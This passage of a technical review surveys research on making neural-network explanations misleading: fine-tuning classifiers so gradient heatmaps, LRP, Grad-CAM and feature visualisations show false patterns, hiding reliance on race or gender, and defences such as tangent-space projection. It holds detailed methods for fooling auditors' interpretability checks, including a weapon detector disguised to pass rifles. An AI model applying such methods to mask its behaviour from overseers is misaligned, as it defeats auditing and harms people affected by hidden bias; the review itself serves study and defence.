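The proof also covers gradient times input and one variant of LRP, as long as the target doesn't highlight zero-valued pixels, because gradient times input always assigns them zero.

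### Discrete features and data without a manifold

*Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) estimated the dimension separately for each class in six image datasets and found that it varied, which suggests that image data lies on several manifolds instead of one. This has little effect on the theorem, because the construction works patch by patch and so applies to each manifold with its own $d$, as long as the manifolds don't touch.

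Discrete features actually help the developer. Gender in the loan example is only ever 1 or −1, so the applicants don't fill a plane. They lie on two parallel lines, one for each gender, and nothing in the data fixes the slope between the lines. The bank could therefore drop the tax feature and replace the term $0.9x$ for gender with

$$0.45\,(3x - x^3)$$

This equals 0.9 at $x = 1$ and −0.9 at $x = -1$, as before, but its slope at both values is zero. The gradient becomes (0, 0.1), and gradient times input also assigns zero to gender, without any suspiciously large numbers. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero would still assign −0.9 to a woman's gender, because it adds up the slope between the baseline and the input. If every feature is discrete, the data are isolated points, so $d$ is zero and the developer can choose the whole gradient.

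Gradients of discrete features are hard to interpret even in a model that wasn't built to mislead. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes that many models treat a yes-or-no feature as a real number, which lets Integrated Gradients use values that no real case can have. Risk models often sort balances and other loan attributes into buckets. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out that the gradient with respect to such an attribute is zero almost everywhere, however much the attribute matters.

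At the other extreme, if the data filled the whole input space, two smooth models that agreed on all possible data would have the same gradient, and the theorem would not help the developer. But an auditor checks only a finite number of inputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study this case in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on a random sample of other inputs.

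They prove that, for differentiable functions in general, gradients are uninformative even when the data fill the space. Given any finite sample, someone can change the function in a tiny region around the explained input to give it any gradient there, without changing any prediction on the sample. Explaining a larger finite number of inputs doesn't help, and neither does capping the size of the gradient. Gradients become informative if the auditor also knows a limit on how fast they can change, because a false gradient would then have to alter predictions nearby. The same kind of limit rules out a fast ripple in the loss.

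The shape of the data matters more for Shapley values than for gradients, because Shapley values depend on the model's output far from the explained input. Günther and colleagues consider models with a constant output in each cell of a fixed grid. Shapley attributions are informative about such models when the data fill the grid. When there are two features that are always equal, the developer can freely set the model's output in the off-diagonal cells, and an auditor can learn nothing from the attributions about predictions on real data (the proof assumes that the model's average output is zero). In this comparison, gradients are therefore less informative than Shapley values when the data aren't confined to a lower-dimensional manifold.

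### Drawing "42" on every image

For real images nobody can write down the coordinates that the proof relies on, so Anders and colleagues trained the manipulated models instead. They started from an ordinary classifier $g$ and fine-tuned a copy $\tilde g$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \|g(x_i) - \tilde g(x_i)\|^2 + \gamma \sum_i \|h_{\tilde g}(x_i) - h^t\|^2$$

over the training images $x_i$. The first term keeps the outputs close to the original ones. The second pulls the attribution $h_{\tilde g}$ towards the target, and $\gamma$, which they set to 4, controls the balance. The target was a picture of the number 42, the same for every image. No developer would choose that as a disguise, but it is a good test of control, since nothing in a photograph of a frog could produce a "42" by accident.

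The experiments used a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST and FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), and VGG16, a larger network, for CIFAR-10. On unseen test images, the attributions closely resembled the target, with a structural similarity of around 0.8 (identical pictures score 1). A single manipulated network could produce the "42" under the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This is a stronger result than the theorem, which doesn't cover Integrated Gradients. Heo and colleagues had already changed the heatmaps of ImageNet networks by fine-tuning, but hadn't made them reproduce an arbitrary picture.

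Anders and colleagues put the change in accuracy at about 0.2 percent. Their own detailed figures, listed by attribution method, show that this is too generous for CIFAR-10:

| Network | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.97% | 94.72% | 92.47% |
| Manipulated: gradient | 98.84% | 94.58% | 91.77% |
| Manipulated: gradient times input | 98.96% | 94.48% | 91.53% |
| Manipulated: Integrated Gradients | 98.95% | 94.65% | 91.62% |
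| Manipulated: LRP | 98.95% | 94.68% | 92.08% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points. At the upper end, at least 94 of the 10,000 test images must have switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Fidelity could be lower than that suggests, because accuracy doesn't reflect switches between two wrong answers, and switches in opposite directions cancel out. The probabilities changed little on average, with a mean squared error between 0.00004 and 0.009. An auditor without the original network would have no reason to suspect an accuracy of 91.5%.

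### Projecting attributions onto the data

Anders and colleagues also propose a defence based on the theorem. The developer can choose the gradient only in directions that leave the manifold, so the defence removes the part of the attribution that points in those directions. At each input, it projects the attribution onto the tangent space, the space of directions in which one can move slightly and still stay among real data. Two models that agree on the whole manifold have the same slope along it, so their projected gradients are identical.

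In the loan example, the direction to remove is $n = (0, 0.4, -1)$, and the projection of a gradient $v$ is

$$Pv = v - \frac{v \cdot n}{n \cdot n}\, n$$

Here $n \cdot n$ is 1.16. The product $v \cdot n$ is 0.04 for the original model and 1160.04 for the manipulated one, and the projection gives about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both. Gender again has by far the largest weight. The projection doesn't quite recover the original weights, because it gives some weight to taxes, which the original model didn't use. No method based only on behaviour on real applicants could do better, since a model that uses income and one that uses taxes can behave identically on those applicants.

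That matters more when the redundant feature duplicates gender. If an applicant's title (Mr or Ms) always matches their gender, projection gives title and gender a weight of 0.45 each, whether the model put its original weight of 0.9 on title or on gender.

A more serious problem is that this calculation treats gender as a continuous variable. An auditor would have to estimate the tangent space from data, for instance by fitting a flat surface through an applicant's nearest neighbours. In this example, applicants of different genders are at least 2 apart, while two of the same gender are never more than about 1.1 apart. The nearest neighbours would therefore normally all have the same gender, so the fitted surface would be a line along which gender is constant, and the projected gradient would be (0, 0.086, 0.034). The defence would erase gender from the attribution of the honest model as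 well as the manipulated one. An auditor looking for discrimination could use it only by handling discrete features separately.

Images don't raise this difficulty in the same form, but estimating their tangent spaces takes a lot of work. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a 30-dimensional surface through each image's neighbours in the training set. This failed on CIFAR-10, where a photograph's nearest neighbours were different scenes instead of slight variations on it. For that dataset, they trained a separate autoencoder for each class. An autoencoder is a network that compresses images to a short code and reconstructs them. They then worked out which directions in image space each decoder could produce. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs, for images of only 32 by 32 pixels. They expected larger images, such as those in ImageNet, to be difficult and require a lot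 of computation.

After projection, the "42" largely disappeared, and the attributions of the original and manipulated networks looked much alike. The projected attributions were also less noisy than ordinary ones.

Anders and colleagues then tested the case of a developer who knows about the defence and trains the network to falsify the projected attributions. On FashionMNIST, these were much harder to falsify than the ordinary attributions had been, even when the weight $\gamma$ on the target rose from 4 to 9. If the tangent space is exact, the developer can falsify them only by changing the model's outputs on real data. If it is estimated, any error in the estimate leaves some room to falsify them without changing those outputs. The test covered only two settings of one training method, so it doesn't establish how far a more determined developer could falsify the projected attributions.

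The auditor would also need an independent sample of data to estimate the tangent space, since the developer keeps the training set. Noise makes the estimation harder. Kohli (2025), in *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization*, explains that the usual local method requires choosing a neighbourhood size, and that people often don't know enough about the data's shape and noise to choose well. The paper proposes a method that uses the structure of the whole dataset and was considerably more robust to noise in experiments.

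Other researchers have built the manifold into the attribution method itself. In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) replace the straight path of Integrated Gradients with one that follows the data, and report much better resistance to attacks on the attribution. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) takes a similar approach to Shapley values. Its attributions withstood off-manifold changes to the model but were less accurate about which features caused the output, much as projection gives credit to taxes, a feature the model doesn't use.

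An auditor can't treat a large off-manifold component as a sign of tampering, because Bordt and colleagues found that honestly trained models can have one too. They generated digit images from an autoencoder, so that they knew the manifold's tangent space exactly, and trained an ordinary classifier on them. On average, 0.31 of the gradient's length lay in this tangent space, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. Training the network to resist adversarial inputs raised the average to 0.68. They also constructed a classification problem on which an honestly trained network makes no errors, yet its gradient is perpendicular to the manifold for almost half of the inputs.

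Srinivas and colleagues prove that gradients lie along the manifold exactly when the model's output is insensitive to small moves off it. Instead of projecting, an auditor could therefore require the developer to supply a model with this insensitivity. But the auditor would have to check for it, which again requires knowing where the manifold is.

A sensible-looking attribution map proves little about the model once the attribution has been projected onto the data's tangent space, the directions that lie along the data. In Bordt and colleagues' user study, people compared the part of an attribution in the tangent space with the remaining part, and picked the first as more structured in 580 of 600 trials. But even a random vector, which has nothing to do with the model, looks structured after the same projection.

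## Fine-tuning image classifiers to move their heatmaps

A year before Anders and colleagues, Heo and colleagues trained networks to change their own attributions. They used much larger networks, trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They had no theorem about which gradients a developer is free to choose. They put the heatmap into the training loss, then measured how far it moved and how much accuracy the network lost.

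### A loss that includes the heatmap

The developer takes a pretrained network with weights $w_0$ and trains it further to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_C(w) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_F(w)$$

$\mathcal{L}_C$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_F$ is a penalty computed from the network's own heatmaps, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight (the experiments used values from 0.25 to 15). Anders and colleagues later used a similar loss, but replaced the first term with one that keeps the outputs close to the original network's. The classification loss only rewards correct answers, so a network fine-tuned with it may start making different mistakes. The later version would therefore be better for a developer trying to preserve a biased model's decisions.

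Backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight affects a loss, works on the penalty because a heatmap is a function of the weights. Take a network with one input and two weights, $S = w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$. When $x$ and $w_1$ are positive, $S = w_1 w_2 x$, so the heatmap, here the input gradient, is $h = w_1 w_2$. To push it towards a target $m$, the developer penalises $(w_1 w_2 - m)^2$. The derivative of that penalty with respect to $w_1$ is $2 w_2 (w_1 w_2 - m)$, so training can reduce the penalty by gradient descent, as it would any other loss.

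In such a small network, changing $h$ also changes $S$, so the two parts of the loss conflict. In a network with millions of weights, many different weight changes can alter its gradients but leave its outputs on real photographs the same.

Grad-CAM needs a backward pass to produce its heatmap. Heo and colleagues' method treats that pass as part of the forward calculation and backpropagates through the whole sequence. It leaves the architecture unchanged, whereas an inspector could find the extra connection in Lerma and Lucas's altered VGG19.

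### Four penalties

Heo and colleagues call a manipulation passive if it makes the heatmap uninformative, and active if it makes the heatmap highlight a specific wrong object. They tried three penalties for passive manipulation and one for active manipulation.

Location fooling pulls every heatmap towards the same mask $m$, which has ones where the heat should appear and zeros elsewhere:

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{d}\, \|h_i(w) - m\|^2$$

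Here $h_i$ is the heatmap for the true class of image $i$, and $d$ is the number of cells in it. The mask was a frame around the edge of the image, one-seventh of the image wide on each side, so it covered 24/49 of the image, or nearly half.

The same penalty works on tabular data. Heo and colleagues trained a network with eight convolutional layers on the Adult dataset, which uses census records to predict income. LRP assigned high importance to race and sex. They then fine-tuned the network with a mask that was zero for those two features. Afterwards, the LRP attribution hid the bias, and accuracy was essentially the same.

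Top-k fooling penalises the scores of the pixels that originally scored highest. If $P_i$ is the top $k$ percent of pixels by score in the original network's heatmap for image $i$, the penalty is the average over images of $\sum_{j \in P_i} |h_{i,j}(w)|$, where $h_{i,j}(w)$ is the score of pixel $j$ under the fine-tuned weights $w$. The penalty doesn't specify which pixels should score highly instead.

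Center-mass fooling shifts the heatmap's center of mass, which is the average pixel position weighted by heat. The penalty is the negative of the distance between the new center and the original one, so training pushes them apart.

Active fooling swaps the heatmaps of two classes. Heo and colleagues chose African elephants and firetrucks, and made 1,300 composite images by arranging pictures of both in two-by-two blocks, with the positions varied so that the network couldn't memorise them. For classes $c_1$ and $c_2$, the penalty on each composite is

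$$\frac{1}{2d}\Big( \|h_{c_1}(w) - h_{c_2}(w_0)\|^2 + \|h_{c_2}(w) - h_{c_1}(w_0)\|^2 \Big)$$

After a successful swap, the heatmap for "elephant" highlights the firetruck. The classification loss still used ordinary ImageNet photographs, separate from the images used for the swap, and Heo and colleagues consider this separation the key to maintaining accuracy.

### How often it worked

Heo and colleagues used each penalty against Grad-CAM and against LRP on three standard convolutional networks (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121), which produced 24 manipulated networks. They computed LRP at the last convolutional stage instead of the pixels because they found it easier to manipulate there.

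They tested the passive penalties on 10,000 held-out ImageNet validation photographs and active fooling on 200 held-out composites. They set the thresholds for success by watching the heatmaps during training and judging when they looked wrong enough. Center-mass fooling succeeds if the heatmap's balance point moves by at least a tenth of the image's diagonal. Active fooling succeeds if the new elephant heatmap's rank correlation with the original firetruck heatmap is at least 0.5 higher than its rank correlation with the original elephant heatmap.

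The threshold for Location fooling is fairly lenient. A heatmap passes if its mean squared difference from the mask is at most 0.2. A completely uniform, uninformative heatmap could score 0.25, so a heatmap can pass with only modestly more heat around the frame than elsewhere. In the example heatmaps, though, the heat is clearly around the edges.

The table gives the percentage of images on which each manipulation fooled the method it targeted. The two numbers for active fooling are for the elephant and firetruck heatmaps.

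| Penalty and target | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Location, LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Top-k, Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Top-k, LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Center-mass, Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Center-mass, LRP | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Active, Grad-CAM | 1.0 / 70.0 | 76.0 / 87.5 | 4.0 / 0.0 |
| Active, LRP | 94.5 / 95.0 | 34.0 / 31.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

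Passive fooling worked on more than half of the images in every case but one. Active fooling was much less reliable. With LRP, it succeeded on VGG19, partly succeeded on ResNet50, and failed on DenseNet121. Heo and colleagues think the threshold for success may be too strict for DenseNet121, since some of its heatmaps became less informative, with heat spread over both objects. They also suspect the result is related to the network's complexity.

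### What it cost in accuracy

Heo and colleagues put the loss in top-1 accuracy at "around 2%". This is fair as an average, since the mean loss across their 24 networks was 1.6 percentage points, but six networks lost more than 2 points. The largest loss was 3.1 points, for ResNet50 after Location fooling of LRP (from 76.1% to 73.0%). Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses, never fell by more than 1.6 points.

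Fidelity for that ResNet50 is therefore at most 96.9%. The comparison doesn't include a network fine-tuned in the same way without the penalty, so it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from hiding the heatmap and how much from further training.

Heo and colleagues checked whether the errors after active fooling were concentrated on elephants and firetrucks, the two classes whose heatmaps were swapped, and concluded that they weren't. That holds for most of the networks, but not obviously for VGG19 fine-tuned against LRP, where the swap worked best. Its accuracy on firetrucks fell from 94% to 78%, while its top-5 accuracy over all classes fell by only 0.6 points. There were just 50 firetruck photographs, so the fall amounts to eight pictures, but it's still a reason to doubt that this swap left the network's recognition of firetrucks intact.

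### Uneven transfer between methods

An auditor might use a different attribution method from the one the developer targeted, so Heo and colleagues measured how often a manipulation aimed at one method also fooled others. This transfer depended heavily on which method was targeted. On ResNet50, Location fooling of LRP also fooled Grad-CAM on 42.1% of images and the plain gradient on 81.1%. Location fooling of Grad-CAM on the same network fooled LRP on 0.8% of images and the plain gradient on none.

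LRP was usually the better target for a developer who wants to fool several methods at once. In seven of the nine combinations of network and passive penalty, attacking LRP affected Grad-CAM more than attacking Grad-CAM affected LRP; both exceptions were on VGG19. All three methods use gradients in some form, which would explain why attacking one affects the others, but Heo and colleagues do not explain the asymmetry.

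Some of the transfer figures are hard to interpret. On DenseNet121, Location fooling of LRP succeeded on 26.6% of LRP heatmaps but on 88.2% of gradient heatmaps, which it didn't target. The results don't include the success rate for an unmodified DenseNet121, which would show whether its gradient heatmaps pass the threshold anyway.

SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. When Heo and colleagues applied Location fooling to VGG19's input gradient, the network lost about 10 points of top-5 accuracy before its SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly false. A network can have a misleading slope at one point with almost no change to its decision boundary. But SmoothGrad averages the slope over a neighbourhood of the image, so the developer has to falsify it throughout that neighbourhood, which interferes with the predictions.

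However, the penalty in this experiment used the plain gradient, and a developer could use the SmoothGrad map instead. Anders and colleagues did the equivalent with Integrated Gradients, another averaging method, and lost less than one point of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their networks and images were much smaller, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but averaging is not enough protection by itself.

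Robust training did not prevent this manipulation either. Heo and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to resist adversarial inputs, then applied Location fooling to its Grad-CAM heatmaps while continuing the robust training. The highlighted regions still moved to the frame, and the network kept its accuracy on both normal and adversarial images.

Grad-CAM had also passed an earlier set of sanity checks, which test whether a method's heatmaps change when someone scrambles the network's weights or its training labels. A method that passes produces heatmaps that depend on the model, but a developer can still change the model to make those heatmaps misleading.

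### Did fine-tuning change the network's real reasoning?

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it might change which parts of the image the network relies on. In that case, the new heatmap would correctly describe the fine-tuned network and wouldn't be misleading.

Heo and colleagues tested this by deleting pixels from 10,000 validation photographs. They ran the test on the original DenseNet121 and on the version they had fine-tuned with the Top-k penalty against Grad-CAM. For each network, they removed pixels in three orders: by score in the original heatmap, highest first; by score in the manipulated heatmap, highest first; and at random. They tracked how much the predictions deteriorated as they removed more pixels. Removing the pixels that a network relies on should worsen its predictions quickly.

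When pixels were removed in the order given by the original heatmap, the two networks deteriorated almost identically. So the pixels that mattered to the original network still mattered to the manipulated one, even though its own heatmap no longer highlighted them. When the manipulated heatmap set the order, both networks deteriorated more slowly than with random removal. This makes sense because the Top-k penalty pushes the scores of the most important pixels towards zero, so they are among the last to be removed.

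This is good evidence that the manipulated heatmap is wrong and not just different, but it covers only one network and one penalty. The other 23 networks might have changed more, and the drop in firetruck accuracy is a hint that at least one did. Similar curves also don't prove that two networks use the same pixels in the same way.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, consider deletion tests unsuitable for studying passive fooling because they measure how a prediction responds to damaged pixels, not how far someone can move the heatmap. That is a good reason not to use them for the paper's aim of comparing how easily different methods can be fooled. Heo and colleagues, however, needed to know which pixels the predictions depend on, so the objection doesn't apply to their use of deletion tests.

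### Newer networks

Piland and colleagues repeated the passive attack on four ImageNet networks: DenseNet-121, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a 2022 convolutional design that borrows ideas from transformers. They again pushed the heat to the edges, but made the false heatmap more realistic by sizing the target so that the heat would spread about as widely as in some normal networks. One pass through the training images was enough and took about five hours per network on a single graphics card.

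They compared ordinary Grad-CAM with a version that explains the chosen class's logit minus the average of the other logits. They also tested Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each cell separately. The figures below are mean squared differences between the heatmaps before and after fine-tuning, on 5,000 photographs, with each heatmap scaled from 0 to 1.

| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
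|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| Grad-CAM on the logit difference | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |

On the three older networks, the logit difference removed more than half of the change. On unmodified networks it gave almost the same heatmaps as Grad-CAM, so an auditor would lose little by using it. Fine-tuning may have partly worked by adding the same function to every logit, which a logit difference cancels. But the logit difference didn't help at all on ConvNeXt-Tiny, so this can't fully explain the results.

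A developer could also include the logit-difference heatmap in the penalty. Piland and colleagues don't report trying this, but the theorem of Anders and colleagues gives no reason to expect much difficulty, since it shows that a developer can change the gradients of logit differences too.

Their ImageNet results show that the heatmaps moved, but they don't include the networks' accuracy after fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether it fell. They report accuracy only for a separate task, telling real irises from fakes such as printouts and patterned contact lenses. On that task, DenseNets trained to highlight the edges scored 0.977, compared with 0.972 for those trained to highlight regions marked by people.

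The evidence that fine-tuning can move heatmaps comes from convolutional networks. VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 have the full set of measurements, while Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt-Tiny lack accuracy figures. Anders and colleagues used smaller networks. The evidence for transformers is indirect. *eXIAA* (2025) changes a vision transformer's attributions, but by altering the image rather than the model. In May 2026, *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* still described the security of explanations in vision-language models as largely unexplored. The fine-tuning objective doesn't need convolutions, only a heatmap that varies smoothly with the weights, so it would be surprising if transformers were immune.

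### From heatmaps to feature visualisations

Researchers have since used the same kind of objective to manipulate explanations of single neurons. One such explanation, a feature visualisation, shows what makes a neuron respond strongly. It can be a set of the real photographs that activate the neuron most (natural) or an image that software generates by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the activation (synthetic).

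Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, attacked visualisations that represent a neuron by the real photographs that activate it most. They fine-tuned the network with a penalty that pushes the neuron's response to its top ten photographs towards zero, and a second term that keeps the network's outputs close to the original ones. In AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, this replaced all of the top photographs they show for one layer and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Fine-tuning can satisfy the penalty by moving a neuron's function to another neuron in the same layer, where the same visualisation then appears. They call this the whack-a-mole problem and measure it separately.

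For synthetic visualisations, *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) used extra circuits built into the network, which anyone inspecting the architecture could find. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, did it with fine-tuning alone. Their method leaves the neuron's response unchanged except in a "tunnel" of artificial images leading from the starting noise to a target image $q^t$. Inside the tunnel, the response becomes

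$$f(q) = -\frac{\gamma}{2}\, \|q^t - q\|^2 + C$$

The gradient of this function is $\gamma (q^t - q)$, which always points toward the target. A step of size $\epsilon$ multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - \epsilon\gamma$. If $\epsilon\gamma$ is 0.1, only about 0.5% of the distance is left after 50 steps. Real photographs lie outside the tunnel, so the network can process them as before.

On ResNet-50, Bareeva and colleagues made the visualisation of the "wolf spider" neuron look like a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the neuron still separated wolf spiders from everything else almost perfectly. The visualisation reproduced the dog's eyes and fur and the green of the ball, but not the layout of the picture. A stronger manipulation reduced accuracy to 66.6% and gave a slightly worse likeness.

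They also tested transformers, including CLIP ViT-L/14, a model trained on captioned images. They used it to build a weapon detector designed to classify assault rifles as harmless. An auditor might notice that the model has an internal feature for assault rifles that counts towards "no weapon". After the manipulation, the visualisation of that feature resembled a gentoo penguin. The detector still classified every assault rifle as harmless and caught 98.0% of other weapons, down from 99.3%.

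Wider networks lost much less accuracy when Bareeva and colleagues replaced a visualisation. In a series of VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the narrowest lost between 30 and 51 points of accuracy, while the widest lost between 2 and 5. This fits the suspicion that active fooling of heatmaps depends on a network's capacity. Active fooling failed on DenseNet121, which has about 8 million weights, compared with about 26 million for ResNet50 and 144 million for VGG19. But these three networks differ in many other ways, and most of VGG19's weights are in its final layers, so the comparison can't show whether capacity is the reason.

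Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, changed both kinds of visualisation at once. Their method raises a neuron's response throughout a small region around a target photograph, so that the photograph ranks highly and the search for a synthetic image ends near it. AlexNet's accuracy fell by less than one point. Bareeva and colleagues object that the method preserves the network's outputs but not its internal workings, so it may have changed the neurons themselves as well as their explanations.

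The objection has some merit. In one AlexNet layer, the neurons' rankings of photographs before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of −0.28, and Nanfack and colleagues themselves concluded that the neurons' behaviour had probably changed. In the next layer the correlation was 0.75, so the rankings there stayed mostly the same.

They then looked at circuits, small subsets of a network's connections that reproduce most of what one neuron does, and found them fairly resistant to this manipulation. When they pruned AlexNet to the 30% of weights that mattered most to a manipulated neuron, the neuron's original visualisation reappeared.

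The software that finds these circuits scores each filter by multiplying its weights by their gradients, which is gradient times input applied to weights instead of pixels. The same kind of penalty can therefore target these scores. A second attack, CircuitBreaker, penalises the network whenever the filters that originally ranked highest still outrank the others. In the published version, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026) report that the correlation between the old and new scores fell from nearly perfect to about 0.6, while the neuron at the end of the circuit worked as before. Attacking several circuits at once was less successful unless they accepted lower accuracy.

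## Training a model to look insensitive to race or gender

Heo and colleagues' experiment on census data hid race and sex in the results of one attribution method, LRP. *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) tried to make a sensitive feature look unimportant in the results of six methods at once. It used small networks on tabular data and also measured whether the altered networks treated groups of people differently. The sensitive feature's scores became very low, but it is much less clear that those low scores were false.

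### A penalty on one column

The developer takes a trained classifier and trains it further to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{ij}} \right|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual classification loss, $x_{ij}$ is the value of the sensitive feature $j$ for person $i$, and $n$ is the number of people in the training data. The added term is the average steepness of the loss in the direction of the sensitive feature. Dimanov and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3 and trained for 100 steps. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 10 worked best. With much larger values, the network ignored every feature and gave everyone the same output.

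Heo and colleagues had used the gradient of a logit instead of the loss, and the difference matters. With two classes, the loss gradient for a person whose true class is $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_j} = -(1 - P_y)\, \frac{\partial (S_y - S_{\text{other}})}{\partial x_j}$$

Adding the same function to both logits doesn't change this, so the network can't satisfy the penalty that way. But the factor $1 - P_y$ lets the network reduce the penalty by raising the probability it gives the true class. If the network gives a person's true class a probability of 99%, only 1% of the slope counts towards the penalty.

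*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) had already used a similar penalty to stop networks from relying on misleading features. In one test, each digit image had a grey patch in a corner. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. Penalising the gradient at the patch solved the problem. This kind of training can therefore make a network stop using a feature, which a developer who wants to keep a biased model would not want.

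### A steep step between two flat points

A penalty on slopes can also leave the dependence in place. Dimanov and colleagues treat yes-or-no features as ordinary numbers, so that the gradient exists. Suppose that gender is coded as 0 or 1 and that a model's probability of approving a loan is

$$P(x) = 0.2 + \frac{0.6}{1 + e^{-20(x - 0.5)}}$$

This function is a smooth step:

| Gender $x$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
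|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of approval | 0.200 | 0.204 | 0.500 | 0.796 | 0.800 |
| Slope | 0.0005 | 0.08 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.0005 |

Based on the slope at 0, changing an applicant's gender from 0 to 1 should raise the probability by 0.0005, but it actually raises it by 0.6. The curve is steep only around 0.5, where there are no applicants, so the steepness would barely affect the penalty. The cubic gender term in the loan example worked the same way, but the bank could write that formula by hand, whereas this step would have to emerge from training.

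Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found that training can produce something similar. They trained a small network to classify points on a plane while penalising its gradient in the vertical direction. The boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at every training point but curved overall, so the prediction still depended on a point's height. Adding a strong penalty on the size of the weights, which makes a network smoother, straightened the boundary. They also proved that a function fitted with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions, can vary with the unwanted feature even if its slope is zero at every training point, unless the function is very smooth.

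Dimanov and colleagues' networks also had a weight penalty, but it is hard to tell from the penalty's size alone whether it was strong enough to prevent a step like the one above.

### Low ranks under six methods

The experiments covered ten combinations of dataset and sensitive feature: age, gender and race in both Adult and COMPAS, age and gender in German credit, and age and marital status in Bank, a set of marketing records. The networks had zero to nine hidden layers of 100 units, and each design was trained from ten random starting points.

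The most detailed results are for gender in the Adult dataset and come from networks with five hidden layers. Ranks run from 0 for the most important feature to 13 for the least. The last two columns give the number of people for whom gender was among the five most important features, averaged over the ten networks. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

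| Method | Mean rank before | Mean rank after | Top five before | Top five after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6.6 | 12.6 | 1,984.7 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 4.3 | 11.5 | 4,485.0 | 3.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.9 | 11.4 | 4,510.5 | 5.3 |
| LIME | 4.4 | 10.6 | 4,029.1 | 28.6 |
| SHAP | 4.5 | 12.0 | 3,821.1 | 0.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2,904.2 | 0.0 |

These counts come from the training data, and they can't be turned into percentages because the total number of people isn't given. But the drop is very large under every method, and Dimanov and colleagues found the same shift for people who weren't in the training data.

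The predictions changed more than in the image experiments. The next table gives the ranges across sensitive features on test data, averaged over all ten network depths:

| Dataset | Accuracy difference (points) | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | −2.7 to −3.1 | 10.3–10.7% |
| Bank | −2.2 to −2.3 | 7.4–7.5% |
| COMPAS | −2.7 to −3.2 | 18.4–19.0% |
| German credit | −4.2 to −5.8 | 15.9–17.7% |

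Accuracy appears to have fallen, but Dimanov and colleagues don't say which model's accuracy they subtracted from the other's. Either way, the change in accuracy understates how many decisions changed. For gender in the Adult dataset, predictions for about 6.5% of people switched between right and wrong in one direction and 3.8% in the other, and most of these switches cancel out in the overall accuracy.

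Fidelity on COMPAS was therefore only about 81%. Dimanov and colleagues describe the number of changed predictions as small, but a developer trying to preserve a particular set of decisions would probably disagree. Dimanov and colleagues also report no comparison with 100 extra training steps without the penalty, so some of the changes may come from the extra training rather than from hiding a feature.

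### No consistent effect on fairness

The main comparison used six measures of unfairness. Demographic parity compares how often each group gets the good outcome, and disparate impact expresses that gap as a ratio. Equal opportunity compares how often each group gets the good outcome among only the people whose true label is good. Equal odds makes that comparison and also compares how often the model is right about people whose true label is bad. Equal accuracy compares how often the model is right about each group. The Theil index measures inequality between the groups.

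Dimanov and colleagues plot the values before and after but do not list them. They found no consistent pattern across the ten cases. Some networks became less fair, some became fairer, and some hardly changed. Equal accuracy changed least. In the appendix to an earlier workshop version, they report that shallower networks consistently became less fair, while deeper ones became less fair on some measures and fairer on others. They call this surprising and do not explain it.

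The two versions also describe the effects on their example networks differently. According to the workshop version, equal opportunity and demographic parity more often got worse. According to the conference version, demographic parity improved, and equal opportunity behaved much as it did when the sensitive feature was removed. So the unfairness often remained, but there is no reliable figure for how much.

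### Did the networks hide the feature or stop using it?

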